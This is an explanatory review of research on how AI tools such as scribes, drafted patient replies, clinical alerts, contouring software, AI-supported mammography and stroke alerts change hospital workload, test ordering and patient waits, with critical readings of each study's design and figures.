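EHRIntelligence reports that US hospitals that exchanged records were 23% less likely to duplicate inpatient blood tests than hospitals that had the same certified software but did not exchange records. The researchers suggested that sharing might help less with blood tests than with scans because the body's chemistry changes quickly, so last week's result may be out of date.

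Doctors may also see a result and not trust it. *When access ≠ acceptance* examines this problem in Chinese hospitals, where doctors' willingness to accept another hospital's results depends partly on the demands of their specialty. A surgeon about to operate, for example, may want a new scan whatever the old one shows.

AI can't alert a doctor to a result that the hospital's system has never received. Shuchami, Lazebnik and colleagues (2026), in *Shall we repeat?*, developed a model to predict whether children who arrive in an emergency department need to repeat blood tests they have just had in the community, but it needs the community results first. A trial could separate the effect of the model from the effect of sharing records by giving some doctors the shared records alone and others the same records with the model's advice. If both groups repeated equally few tests, the benefit would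 come from the shared records.

### When AI leads to more tests

AI can also increase testing. A false alarm on an X-ray can lead to a CT, and the CT may reveal an incidental finding, such as a harmless spot, that needs further scans over the following months.

In LungIMPACT, the software marked a pale patch on about a fifth of the X-rays. If every mark had led to a CT, 1,000 X-rays would have led to about 200 CTs within two weeks instead of 32, although only about six in 1,000 patients had lung cancer. Radiologists prevented most of these extra CTs by overruling the software, but experts later found something to act on in some of the X-rays where radiologists had overruled it.

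The measured increase was far smaller, about four extra CTs per 1,000 X-rays within two weeks, and may be due to chance. If the increase was real, the extra CTs brought no benefit that the trial could detect. A full count would also require following these patients for a year or more, to include the scans and biopsies that incidental findings led to.

More testing can be a good result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart-attack model identified patients who needed a test and had not received one. Researchers who count only the total number of tests can't distinguish a tool that finds such patients from one that raises false alarms, so they also need to record how many of the extra tests changed a patient's treatment.

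### Scribes and chatbots

Few studies of AI scribes or chatbots measure test ordering. The main outcomes of the scribe trials in Los Angeles and Wisconsin were time per note and clinicians' wellbeing. The study of scribes in Stanford's emergency department measured the time doctors spent ordering tests, but only to check that the visits with a scribe weren't simply easier. Chatbot trials usually measure diagnosis. For example, Stanford's *News & Announcements* describes a randomised trial in which doctors and AI reasoned separately and then combined their views, which improved diagnostic accuracy.

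AI tools could lead doctors to order more tests or fewer. Most of the Atlanta hospitalists who used AI had asked it for possible diagnoses, and a longer list may prompt a doctor to order more tests to rule them out. It may also help her identify the one test she needs. An AI scribe could also record a symptom that the doctor would have left out of her note, and a colleague who reads it may investigate. Hospitals already have the data to measure the effect on testing, because the EHR that records time spent on notes also records every blood test and scan.

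## Field studies of the work that AI tools add or move

Interviews and usage logs show that staff often save time on a task with AI but then spend some of it checking the result, or take over work that colleagues used to do. Hospitals rarely reorganise care to use the remaining time, for reasons ranging from slow purchasing to fear of lawsuits. Much of this evidence comes from small groups of people at a few hospitals. It is good for showing how a tool saves or adds time, but it can't show how common an effect is or its average size.

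### Where the time saved in radiotherapy went

To plan radiotherapy, staff outline each healthy organ near the tumour on up to a hundred images from a CT scan, so that the radiation can avoid it. This task is called contouring, and AI can now draft the outlines. For *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 clinical scientists, radiographers, dosimetrists (who calculate radiation doses) and oncologists at five English cancer centres that had used such tools for at least a year.

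A clinical scientist said that contouring by hand took between half an hour and two hours per patient, while the AI took five or ten minutes and ran unsupervised. Staff then review the contours and an oncologist approves them, as before. One oncologist estimated that about three-quarters need no changes, most of the rest need small corrections, and about 2% are so poor that they have to be redone from scratch. The tools work less well on patients whose anatomy has changed after surgery. At a centre that treats some patients lying face down, the software confused left and right.

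Staff at all five centres were positive about the tools, and one oncologist said they could no longer do without AI. But staff did not see patients moving through treatment faster. The centres still work to the same national deadlines for cancer treatment. An oncologist still has to be available to approve each plan, and the treatment machines can take only a limited number of patients a day.

Few interviewees said their workload had become lighter, and much of the saved time went into treating more patients. Demand had risen, and a clinical scientist said that without AI the centre would have needed more staff to treat patients by the deadlines. A radiographer said that half an hour saved on contouring gave them another half hour to perfect the treatment plan, and a second radiographer used the time to improve the service. One centre could more easily offer adaptive radiotherapy, in which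 staff make a new plan each day to match the position of the patient's organs. Speed matters because a filling bladder can push the target out of place within five minutes.

If a centre treats more patients with the same staff and the same waits, AI may have prevented the waits from growing. Baeza and colleagues did not compare waits with those at centres without AI, so we can't tell from their interviews whether it did. Some departments may have gained more visibly. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 19 people, nearly all health professionals in cancer care. One said that a shortage of radiation oncologists in Sweden had left the department permanently behind, but that it was now back on schedule. The oncologists' time may have been the bottleneck there.

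### Who schedules the X-ray

A Danish hospital unintentionally moved work between staff when it used speech recognition, which types a doctor's dictation straight into the patient's record. Unlike an AI scribe, this software does not draft notes from the consultation. The University of Copenhagen's *AI was supposed to ease doctors' workload* (2026) reports that the researcher Silja Vase followed doctors, medical secretaries and IT staff at the hospital for two years.

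Secretaries used to type up doctors' dictation and schedule the X-rays and other tests mentioned in it. Once the software did the typing, doctors had to do the scheduling. Some of them printed out the record and marked it with a special code so that a secretary could still book the test.

Doctors also had to stop to correct the software's mistakes, about 602 times a month or more than 40 times a shift by Vase's calculation. The two figures are consistent if the first is for one doctor who works about 15 shifts a month. The time this adds to a shift depends on how long each correction takes, which the university's account does not include. Forty corrections would take about seven minutes at ten seconds each, or 40 minutes at a minute each.

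The corrections also served as training data for the software, but staff couldn't see whether they improved it. A technical fault once stopped a whole department's corrections from reaching the vendor for a year, and nobody noticed. The corrections probably weren't improving the software much, or someone would have noticed when the improvement stopped.

One of Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees praised speech recognition for removing the administrative step, because colleagues could then read the record sooner. Speech recognition can make records available sooner and still add to doctors' work. Researchers who measured only how quickly the record was ready would judge the Danish system a success and miss the doctors' extra work.

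### Why some doctors gave up their scribe

Most trials of AI scribes enrolled clinicians who wanted one, but Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026) also interviewed doctors who didn't. Their study, *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, included 25 physicians at UC Davis Health in California, which offered Abridge's scribe to its outpatient doctors. Seven had never used it, nine used it for up to ten notes a week, and nine used it for more than ten.

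Several physicians complained that the scribe did not fit the way they wrote notes. One normally copied the previous note forward and updated it. The scribe started afresh each time and took no instructions, so this physician had to delete and redo its text. Another gave the scribe back after finding that it put information in the wrong places and slowed the work down. A third pointed out that it did not read the patient's earlier records, so it lacked the background to conversations about known conditions such as heart failure.

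Frequent users had changed their habits to suit the AI scribe. One wrote a note before each visit with the patient's history and previous plan, then pasted the scribe's text underneath. Another built a template with help from a specialist in the record system. A third began announcing each topic during the visit, because this made the scribe start a new paragraph instead of running everything together.

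All users had to watch an 11-minute training video, but some did not watch it closely and learned by trial and error. Ketchersid and colleagues think this is one reason many did not know about the more advanced functions. Some of the doctors who didn't adopt the scribe also objected to improving a company's product without pay. One had heard that the software might learn from edits and deleted its text instead of editing it.

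Where doctors work may also affect whether they use the scribe. All seven physicians who had never used it divided their time about equally between clinics and hospital wards, while six of the nine frequent users worked mainly in clinics. The numbers are small, but doctors who spend half their time on wards have less reason to learn a tool for clinic visits. Two members of the research team held leadership roles in digital health at UC Davis, although the interviewer did not.

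The amount of editing also varies widely between doctors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians in one pilot changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and ear, nose and throat specialists changed far more than family doctors. The pilot had editing data for only 960 of its 7,545 notes, so the median for all notes may be different.

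The number of words changed is also a poor measure of editing time, because a doctor can delete a paragraph faster than she can notice a missing symptom. *For the record*, a review of speech tools in health care, describes simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Doctors in the UCLA trial spent about as long on a whole note before they had a scribe, though the simulated notes may have been harder.

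Other evidence is more favourable. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a non-randomised trial, found no sign that AI led to more revisions. The average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among doctors who used AI and from 1.27 to 1.23 among those who did not, though the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. These counts leave out the time doctors spent reading drafts that needed no revision.

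Reading time may help explain why people overestimate the time they save. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* found that users of generative AI for documentation estimated a saving of about 26 minutes a day, yet their documentation burden was not significantly different from that of similar colleagues who didn't use AI. Doctors may also count work that a scribe doesn't do. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, physicians reported spending much longer on documentation than the system recorded them editing notes, perhaps because they included prescriptions and referrals.

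### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Patients sent American doctors 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020, and office visits also rose, according to Olsen (2026) in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*. Several hospitals therefore have software that drafts a reply as soon as a message arrives. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* describes such software at the University of California, San Diego, which drafted answers to general questions and to messages about refills, test results and paperwork, usually within a minute.

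Clinicians do not use most AI-drafted replies to patients. A New York University team followed more than 55,000 messages over ten months, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The resulting paper, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, reports that clinicians used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the team refined the instructions to the AI. Replies took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, according to NYU Stern.

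Time spent reading unused drafts can easily cancel that saving. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that clinicians never answered. If clinicians send 100 replies and start 19.4% of them from a draft, they save about 466 seconds in total. Spending six seconds on each of the other 81 drafts would use up that time. If they also look at the drafts for the 400 messages they don't answer, one second per unused draft would be enough to use it up.

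The researchers couldn't tell how often clinicians read drafts they didn't use. They estimated that when clinicians did read an unused draft, they spent 135% more time on the message, TechTarget reports.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages that 100 physicians answered over 16 weeks at a large academic hospital outside the English-speaking world. The study measures reading time and writing time separately.

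| How the physician replied | Median time before starting the reply | Median writing time | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| From a draft, keeping at least 10% of it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| From a draft, keeping less than 10% of it | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

Physicians who kept a reasonable part of the draft spent longer reading but then wrote faster, and their total time was not significantly different. Those who started from a draft but discarded nearly all of it took the longest. Physicians chose which messages to answer from a draft, so the groups may also have answered different kinds of messages.

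Two early American pilots of AI-drafted replies had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that doctors in San Diego spent longer reading and sent longer replies, while the time they took to reply did not change. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports that clinicians at Stanford used 20% of the drafts after five weeks. The time they spent reading or writing did not change, but their scores for task load and emotional exhaustion improved. Some trials of scribes found the same combination.

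The largest study, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026. It covered 983,154 first replies from 1,542 clinicians between March 2023 and May 2025, according to *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026). The hospital introduced the drafting tool in December 2024. Turnaround time was 8.6% longer afterward, but 29.5% shorter when a clinician used the tool.

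Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the tool's effect. Clinicians may use drafts mainly for simple messages that they would have answered quickly anyway, in which case the 29.5% would overstate the effect. The 8.6% could reflect a growing number of messages rather than the tool. The headline of Overton (2026), *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, mentions only the faster replies, although the summary also includes the longer turnaround after adoption.

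In the Columbia study, evening and weekend work did not change significantly overall. For questions about test results that arrived during the day, using a draft reduced the share of replies sent after hours by 3.67 percentage points. For messages that arrived outside working hours, it raised that share by 4.52 points. Yesil suggests that a draft makes it easier to answer from home. If so, patients hear back sooner because doctors are working in their own time. The after-hours results depended on how the researchers defined working hours.

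Some of the editing could be avoidable. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of what doctors change in the drafts. Messages that involved interpreting clinical information took the most time each, but scheduling changes were so frequent that they took more time in total. A clinic might save more time by sending scheduling questions straight to its booking staff than by improving the drafts, and that workflow change wouldn't necessarily need AI.

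Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that the drafts often differed from what clinicians would have written, and that editing a draft heavily can take longer than writing a reply from scratch. The study mainly compared texts, so it is weaker evidence about time than the usage logs.

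### Alerts that add a task

Alerts can also create work when they don't change a decision. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, gives the example of software that flags a patient as likely to deteriorate. The clinician may already know this, but still has to check the data behind the score, acknowledge the alert, and record whether she agrees. With dozens of alerts in a shift, staff can start to dismiss them unread, which is known as alert fatigue.

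Modi cites a study by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a higher workload and more emotional exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate. Staff on wards with sicker patients probably get more alerts and are more tired anyway, so the alerts may not be the whole cause. Modi argues for redesigning work and presents no new data.

Clinicians prefer alerts that interrupt them less. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, showed mock alerts to 11 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Ten preferred a version in which they had to opt in to the AI's suggestion. In contrast, UCLA's alert about repeat HbA1c tests, which had a large effect, applied its advice to drop the test unless the clinician overrode it. The design clinicians prefer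 may therefore change fewer decisions, though the Emory clinicians judged a different kind of alert and never used it on real patients.

The Emory team also surveyed 57 clinicians about trust. Three-quarters said they would trust AI's advice on a stable patient, but 44% said they would for a critically ill one. If clinicians act this way in practice, they will check AI's advice most carefully when treating critically ill patients, which is also when they have the least time.

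### Why hospitals rarely reorganise around a tool

Installing the software can take so long that the workflow gets little attention. For a European project called CAIDX, Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, interviewed 55 people in Denmark, Germany, Poland and Sweden, including doctors, managers, IT staff, lawyers and software developers. Interviewees said that introducing an AI tool usually took many months, and sometimes more than a year.

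Purchasing, IT, legal and data protection departments all have a say, and even people who had been through the process found it hard to reconstruct. The software often needs data from several hospital systems that don't connect easily. One radiologist said some promising tools didn't seem worth trying because the price would rule them out and the work of trying them would be wasted.

Hospitals also try to protect doctors' time by leaving them out of early decisions, and then buy tools that don't suit the work. A company director complained that when he invited doctors to discuss a product, the head physician or a researcher came instead of the emergency doctors who would use it every day. Goerss and colleagues based their formal analysis on 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock, Germany, then asked the other sites whether the findings matched their own. The results may therefore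 describe German hospitals better than Danish ones.

In many of these hospitals, no one was clearly responsible for the whole process. A single motivated doctor often drove a project without the time or technical knowledge to finish it. Redesigning a care pathway is even harder, because the delays are often in other departments. The radiotherapy staff who saved time on contouring could not free up an oncologist or buy another treatment machine. Some Danish and Swedish hospitals have set up central innovation offices to coordinate such projects. The CAIDX team reports good experiences with these offices, but did not measure whether patients' waiting times changed.

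Payment rules are a plausible obstacle to patients benefiting from the time AI saves, but the evidence is mostly opinion. In Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients* (2026), an account of a conference panel, the cardiologist Haider Warraich asks what incentive a health system would have to spend saved time on longer visits. Carolyn Jasik of the health technology company Verily expects AI to bring doctors closer to their patients, but she says the payment system stands in the way and thinks some patients will pay extra for more time. A clinic paid per visit earns more from an additional visit and loses income when a phone call makes one unnecessary. Researchers could test whether payment matters by comparing how clinics paid per visit and clinics paid a fixed sum per patient use the time they save.

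Fear of legal liability seems to depend on whether a doctor can check the AI's work. A UC Davis physician in a specialty that attracts many lawsuits worried about how a slightly incorrect note would look in court. CAIDX interviewees asked who would be responsible if a doctor and an AI system reached different diagnoses. But Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees did not see accountability as a serious obstacle with images, which they could judge for themselves. If that is typical, liability will matter most in the workflows that save the most staff time, where AI acts before anyone checks its result.

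Baeza and colleagues argue that staff welcomed AI contouring because it took over only the first draft, which many found tedious to produce, and left the decision to them. "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps," one oncologist said. They contrast this with an earlier study by Scarbrough and colleagues, in which radiologists felt that diagnostic AI intruded on their role.

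Changes to who makes a decision are more substantial. One of Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees said that with AI, some breast screening images go to one doctor instead of two. Another, whose clinic was preparing for 3D screening, said changing all its routines was a big challenge but expected it to be worthwhile.

### The case for leaving the workflow alone

Staff may accept a tool partly because it leaves their workflow unchanged. The radiotherapy staff had little to learn, because the contours appeared on their usual list and they reviewed them as they would a colleague's. Khumalo and Alaqra conclude that adoption depends on a tool fitting smoothly into existing work. Vase argues that hospitals should adapt the technology to their workflows, not the other way round.

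It may also be safer if a person who knows how to do the task still checks the result. *For the record* cites a study of notes made with speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A hospital that removed the review to save time would have to show that its software no longer made such errors or that something else caught them.

Modi takes the opposite view, that hospitals should redesign the workflow before introducing a tool, and should remove tasks to make room for it. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the Danish hospital did change its workflow when it took typing away from secretaries, apparently without planning who would schedule the tests. Mapping the secretaries' work beforehand, as Modi recommends, might have prevented the problem that Vase observed.

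There is less agreement about how much checking to keep, and the answer depends on whether staff actually do it. Some of the UC Davis physicians suspected that colleagues signed AI-generated notes without reviewing them properly. Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees also described people relying too much on AI and looking less critically at its results. In radiotherapy, senior staff still teach trainees to contour by hand first so that they can recognise a bad outline. If reviewers only glance at the drafts, the hospital spends staff time on the old workflow without getting its protection. A hospital could measure how well reviewers check by adding known errors to a sample of test drafts and counting how many they catch.

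## Trials and case reports of care reorganised around AI

A few studies have tested AI together with a change in who does which step. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Stroke teams in Houston began treatment about 11 minutes sooner when an AI alert reached all of them at once. Neither trial can show how much of the gain came from the AI rather than the new way of working.

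### One radiologist instead of two

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, because one may see a cancer that the other misses. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that these programmes are short of radiologists. The workload is also likely to grow, because guidelines now recommend screening a wider range of ages.

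In the Swedish MASAI trial, software called Transpara was used to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. It scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. Most women's mammograms therefore no longer had a second reading. The software also highlighted suspicious areas.

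The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this arrangement or to standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the readings and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

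| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Called back but no cancer found | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
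| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44% cut in readings follows almost entirely from the rule that only mammograms scoring 10 get a second reading. If a tenth of mammograms score 10, the number of readings per woman falls from 2 to 1.1, or by 45%, however accurate the software is. A hospital could save as many readings by choosing nine women in ten at random for a single reading. The AI is meant to choose them so that few cancers are missed for lack of a second reader, and the cancer results show whether it does.

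The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish that interval cancers fell. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, and the new arrangement narrowly met that limit.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomised groups of this size should have started with about the same number of cancers, so some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening round or later. Others may never have harmed the woman, but detecting them also raises the measured sensitivity. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which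 have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade.

MASAI's design doesn't allow the effects of its two uses of AI to be separated. The highlighted areas may have helped radiologists find more cancers, while the scores reduced the number of readings. Testing this would have required a group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the highlights. An earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI without removing a reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading, so AI seems able to improve screening when nobody's role shrinks, although this arrangement adds work rather than reducing it as MASAI's does.

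The result also depends on the software version. In a retrospective comparison, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the older version would therefore have sent about one in eight of those cancers to a single radiologist.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* lists further limits. The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, its radiologists had moderate to high experience, and it did not assess cost-effectiveness. It also counted readings rather than the hours radiologists spent on them, and radiologists may spend longer on a mammogram when they know no colleague will check it. The main outcomes did not include whether women got their results or biopsies sooner.

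### An alert to the whole stroke team

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. A specialist can remove the clot through a thin tube threaded up from the groin. This procedure, called thrombectomy, helps less the later it starts. First, someone has to notice the blocked artery on a CT scan, and then several teams have to get ready, including neurology, anaesthesia, imaging and patient transport.

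*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a stepped-wedge trial at four Houston stroke centres. Viz.AI software analysed each scan and alerted the whole care team by phone, usually within five minutes. Team members, who had previously been notified one after another, could then prepare at the same time. They could also view the images and message one another in the same app. The alert often arrived before the images were available on the hospital's own system.

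The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a median of about 100 minutes. Nearly all of the time saved came after the CT scan began. The time to a clot-dissolving injection did not change significantly, perhaps because fewer teams have to coordinate to give one.

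The estimate held up when the researchers allowed for gradual improvement over the 14 months, but with a wider interval, from about half a minute to 22 minutes. The trial also had only four hospitals, which is few for a trial that randomises hospitals, and the academic centre always went last because it needed longer to prepare. Patients transferred from other hospitals were left out; doctors have usually decided on the procedure before these patients arrive.

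Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients (31%) to 13 of 103 (13%), a far larger drop than an 11-minute difference should produce. Length of stay and the share of patients who could live independently after 90 days did not change significantly. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation for the drop in deaths. They note that somewhat fewer patients in the later group had a blocked carotid artery or a serious bleed, though neither difference was significant.

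Each centre switched on its alerts, image viewer and messaging together, so the trial could not separate their effects. A later analysis of the same trial, *Workflow Improvements From Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Algorithms* (Ebirim, Le and Samaha, 2026), suggests that messaging may have mattered. Each additional comment per patient in the app was associated with a further reduction of 2.6 minutes, while the number of people using the app made no detectable difference. On that estimate, a team that wrote six comments per patient instead of two would start about 10 minutes sooner, close to the whole effect in the trial.

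That suggests much of the time saved came from the conversation, but the evidence is weak. The analysis covered 101 patients, and the interval around the 2.6-minute estimate runs from almost zero to 5.1 minutes. Teams that write more may also be better organised in other ways. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that staff may have worked faster because colleagues could watch each case in real time. They cite a hospital that sped up clot-dissolving treatment without AI by announcing its treatment times over pagers.

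### Stroke networks in England and elsewhere

A study from England has much more data but a weaker design. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, 2025) covers 452,952 patients at all 107 hospitals that admitted stroke patients between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-six of the hospitals introduced Brainomix 360 Stroke, which analyses brain scans.

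NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that the share of patients who had a thrombectomy doubled at the 26 hospitals using the software, from 2.3% to 4.6%. *NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients* (Wilkinson, 2025) reports that the share also rose at hospitals without the software, from 1.6% to 2.6%. The same proportional rise at the 26 hospitals would have brought their share to about 3.7%, so the software can account for roughly 0.9 of the 2.3 percentage points. The odds of a thrombectomy rose 24% more at hospitals with the software than at those without it (confidence interval 8% to 43%), a statistically significant difference.

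NHS England also reports that at smaller stroke centres, use of the AI was associated with 64 fewer minutes between a patient's arrival and transfer to another hospital. This is nearly six times the Houston reduction, and there is more time to save when a patient has to change hospitals. However, staff used the software for only 15,377 of the 71,017 patients in this part of the study. They may have used it mostly for patients who already looked like candidates for thrombectomy, whom they would have transferred quickly anyway. The hospitals may also have changed their transfer arrangements during those five years. The NHS gave AI stroke software to all stroke centres in England in summer 2024, so researchers can no longer compare them with English hospitals that lack it.

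Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* followed 970 thrombectomy patients at a Swedish hospital. The adjusted median time from CT to the start of the procedure fell from 47 minutes to 36 while staff were learning to use the software, and to 35 afterwards. This is close to the Houston result, but the study had no comparison group. In *CATalyze-AI*, a before-and-after study of different software at two local stroke centres, the share of patients transferred stayed at 37%. The share who had a thrombectomy rose from 13.3% to 15.4%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

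### AI at every step of a hospital stay

OrthoPilot, a system developed in Shanghai and built on a language model, supports the care of patients with bone, joint and muscle problems from admission to rehabilitation. It looks up a patient's scans, test results and records, searches guidelines and research, and proposes a diagnosis, a surgical plan, orders for drugs and tests, a discharge summary or a rehabilitation plan.

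*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 8,240 inpatients at Ruijin Hospital between September 2025 and April 2026. Half received standard care, and doctors treating the other half saw OrthoPilot's advice before making their decisions.

| | Standard care | With OrthoPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated per bed over eight months | 11.90 | 13.06 |
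| Doctors' mental demand (higher is worse) | 65 | 49 |
| Doctors' frustration (higher is worse) | 53 | 39 |
| Nurses' score for time spent on documentation | 3.93 | 2.95 |
| Patients positive about the information they got | 56% | 66% |
| Patients positive about rehabilitation advice at discharge | 52% | 61% |

All these differences were statistically significant, and the average stay was also significantly shorter. Doctors wrote fewer notes that took longer than nine minutes, but entering orders took as long as before. Nurses answered patients' questions no faster. Patients understood explanations better, but their ratings of staff's attitude, patience and respect did not change.

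As Li and colleagues describe the OrthoPilot trial, patients in both groups went from admission through diagnosis and surgery to discharge in the usual order, and doctors kept responsibility for every final decision. With OrthoPilot, software gathered the evidence and wrote the first draft, but no one took over a colleague's role and no result automatically triggered a different next step. OrthoPilot is therefore best described as a tool that doctors used at many steps of the existing pathway, although Li and colleagues contrast it with systems that make a suggestion and leave the pathway as it was. If the gain is real, it counts against the view that hospitals must reorganise before AI can improve their output.

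With about 4,120 patients in each group, the figures for patients per bed imply that the OrthoPilot group needed about 315 beds and the standard group about 346. This difference is easy to interpret if each group had its own wards, but if the groups shared wards, it depends on how the researchers divided the beds between them. The shorter stay is more convincing evidence of a gain because length of stay can be measured for each patient. But staff knew which group each patient was in, and doctors who believed in the system may have discharged OrthoPilot patients a little earlier.

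The workload results have a similar weakness. The statistical tests for doctors and nurses compared paired scores, so the same people rated work with and without OrthoPilot, and they knew which they were rating. Doctors who treated patients in both groups may also have applied what they learned from the system to patients treated without it, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

A separate study suggests that OrthoPilot improves decisions. Thirty doctors worked through 1,870 complex cases with and without it, at least six weeks apart. The share of cases in which every key decision from admission to surgery met the study's standard rose from 16.6% without OrthoPilot to 27.2% with it. Better decisions could shorten a stay by avoiding a late change of plan, but the trial doesn't show that this happened. Li and colleagues say it is also not yet clear whether patients benefit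 after they leave hospital.

The trial took place only at Ruijin, the hospital that OrthoPilot suits best. Ruijin's orthopaedic department helped build the system, using the records of 183,472 of the hospital's patients. OrthoPilot got 82% of diagnoses right on past cases from Ruijin, but 73% on past cases from 60 other hospitals. At the hospital where it did worst, it got 46% right.

### Waits at a hospital in Hebei

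*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation in Routine Care* (Tian, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes three AI systems at a teaching hospital with about 3,300 beds in Hebei Province, northern China. The most widely used one takes over a step from the doctor by collecting the patient's history and symptoms before the consultation, so the doctor starts with a structured summary. The second supports meetings where specialists discuss cancer cases, and the third helps monitor treatment with duloxetine, an antidepressant.

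Mean waiting time fell from 18 minutes in the six months before the first system was introduced to 13 minutes afterwards. This was probably time spent waiting at the clinic, so it does not measure how many days patients waited for an appointment. Patient satisfaction rose from 95.4% to 98.9%. According to the hospital's own monitoring records, consultations became about 40% more efficient and documentation about 80% more efficient.

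The study has no comparison group. It uses hospital totals, not records of individual visits, so the researchers could not test most of the results for statistical significance. The baseline ran from February to July and the later period from August 2024 to January 2026, so the two cover different seasons. A new booking system or a few more doctors could also have shortened the wait. Tian and colleagues do not claim that the AI caused the change.

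The figures are also hard to reconcile. If doctors could see 40% more patients an hour and no more patients came, the average wait should have fallen by at least half, to about 9 minutes or less, by the queueing formula for a single doctor. It fell by 28%, from 18 minutes to 13. Perhaps the 40% applied only to visits with the software, or doctors used the time saved to see more patients. If the 13 minutes is an average over all outpatients, the share who used the software also matters. If one in ten used it, their waits would have had to fall by 50 minutes each to lower the average by five, but they had been waiting only 18 minutes.

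The Hebei hospital is still a useful example of what can change, because history-taking, traditionally part of a doctor's work, happened earlier and without the doctor. Tian and colleagues think the system spread from five departments to 53 specialties partly because it removed repetitive questions and left the decisions to doctors. Staff in English radiotherapy departments similarly welcomed AI that did only the first draft.

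### Surgical hubs, a reorganisation without AI

England's surgical hubs are a comparison from outside AI. In an ordinary hospital, a surge of emergencies can take surgeons, operating theatres and beds away from planned operations. A hub does only planned, routine surgery, such as hip replacements and cataract operations, with theatres, beds and staff separate from those used for emergency care.

*High-Volume, Low-Complexity Surgical Hubs in England* (Anteneh, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 hospitals that opened hubs between April 2020 and March 2024 with 61 that did not. In a difference-in-differences analysis, hubs reduced the average wait by an estimated 10 days (7.6%), with a wide margin of error, from roughly 1 day to 20. Hospitals with hubs performed 14.5% more surgery for each pound spent on senior doctors' time.

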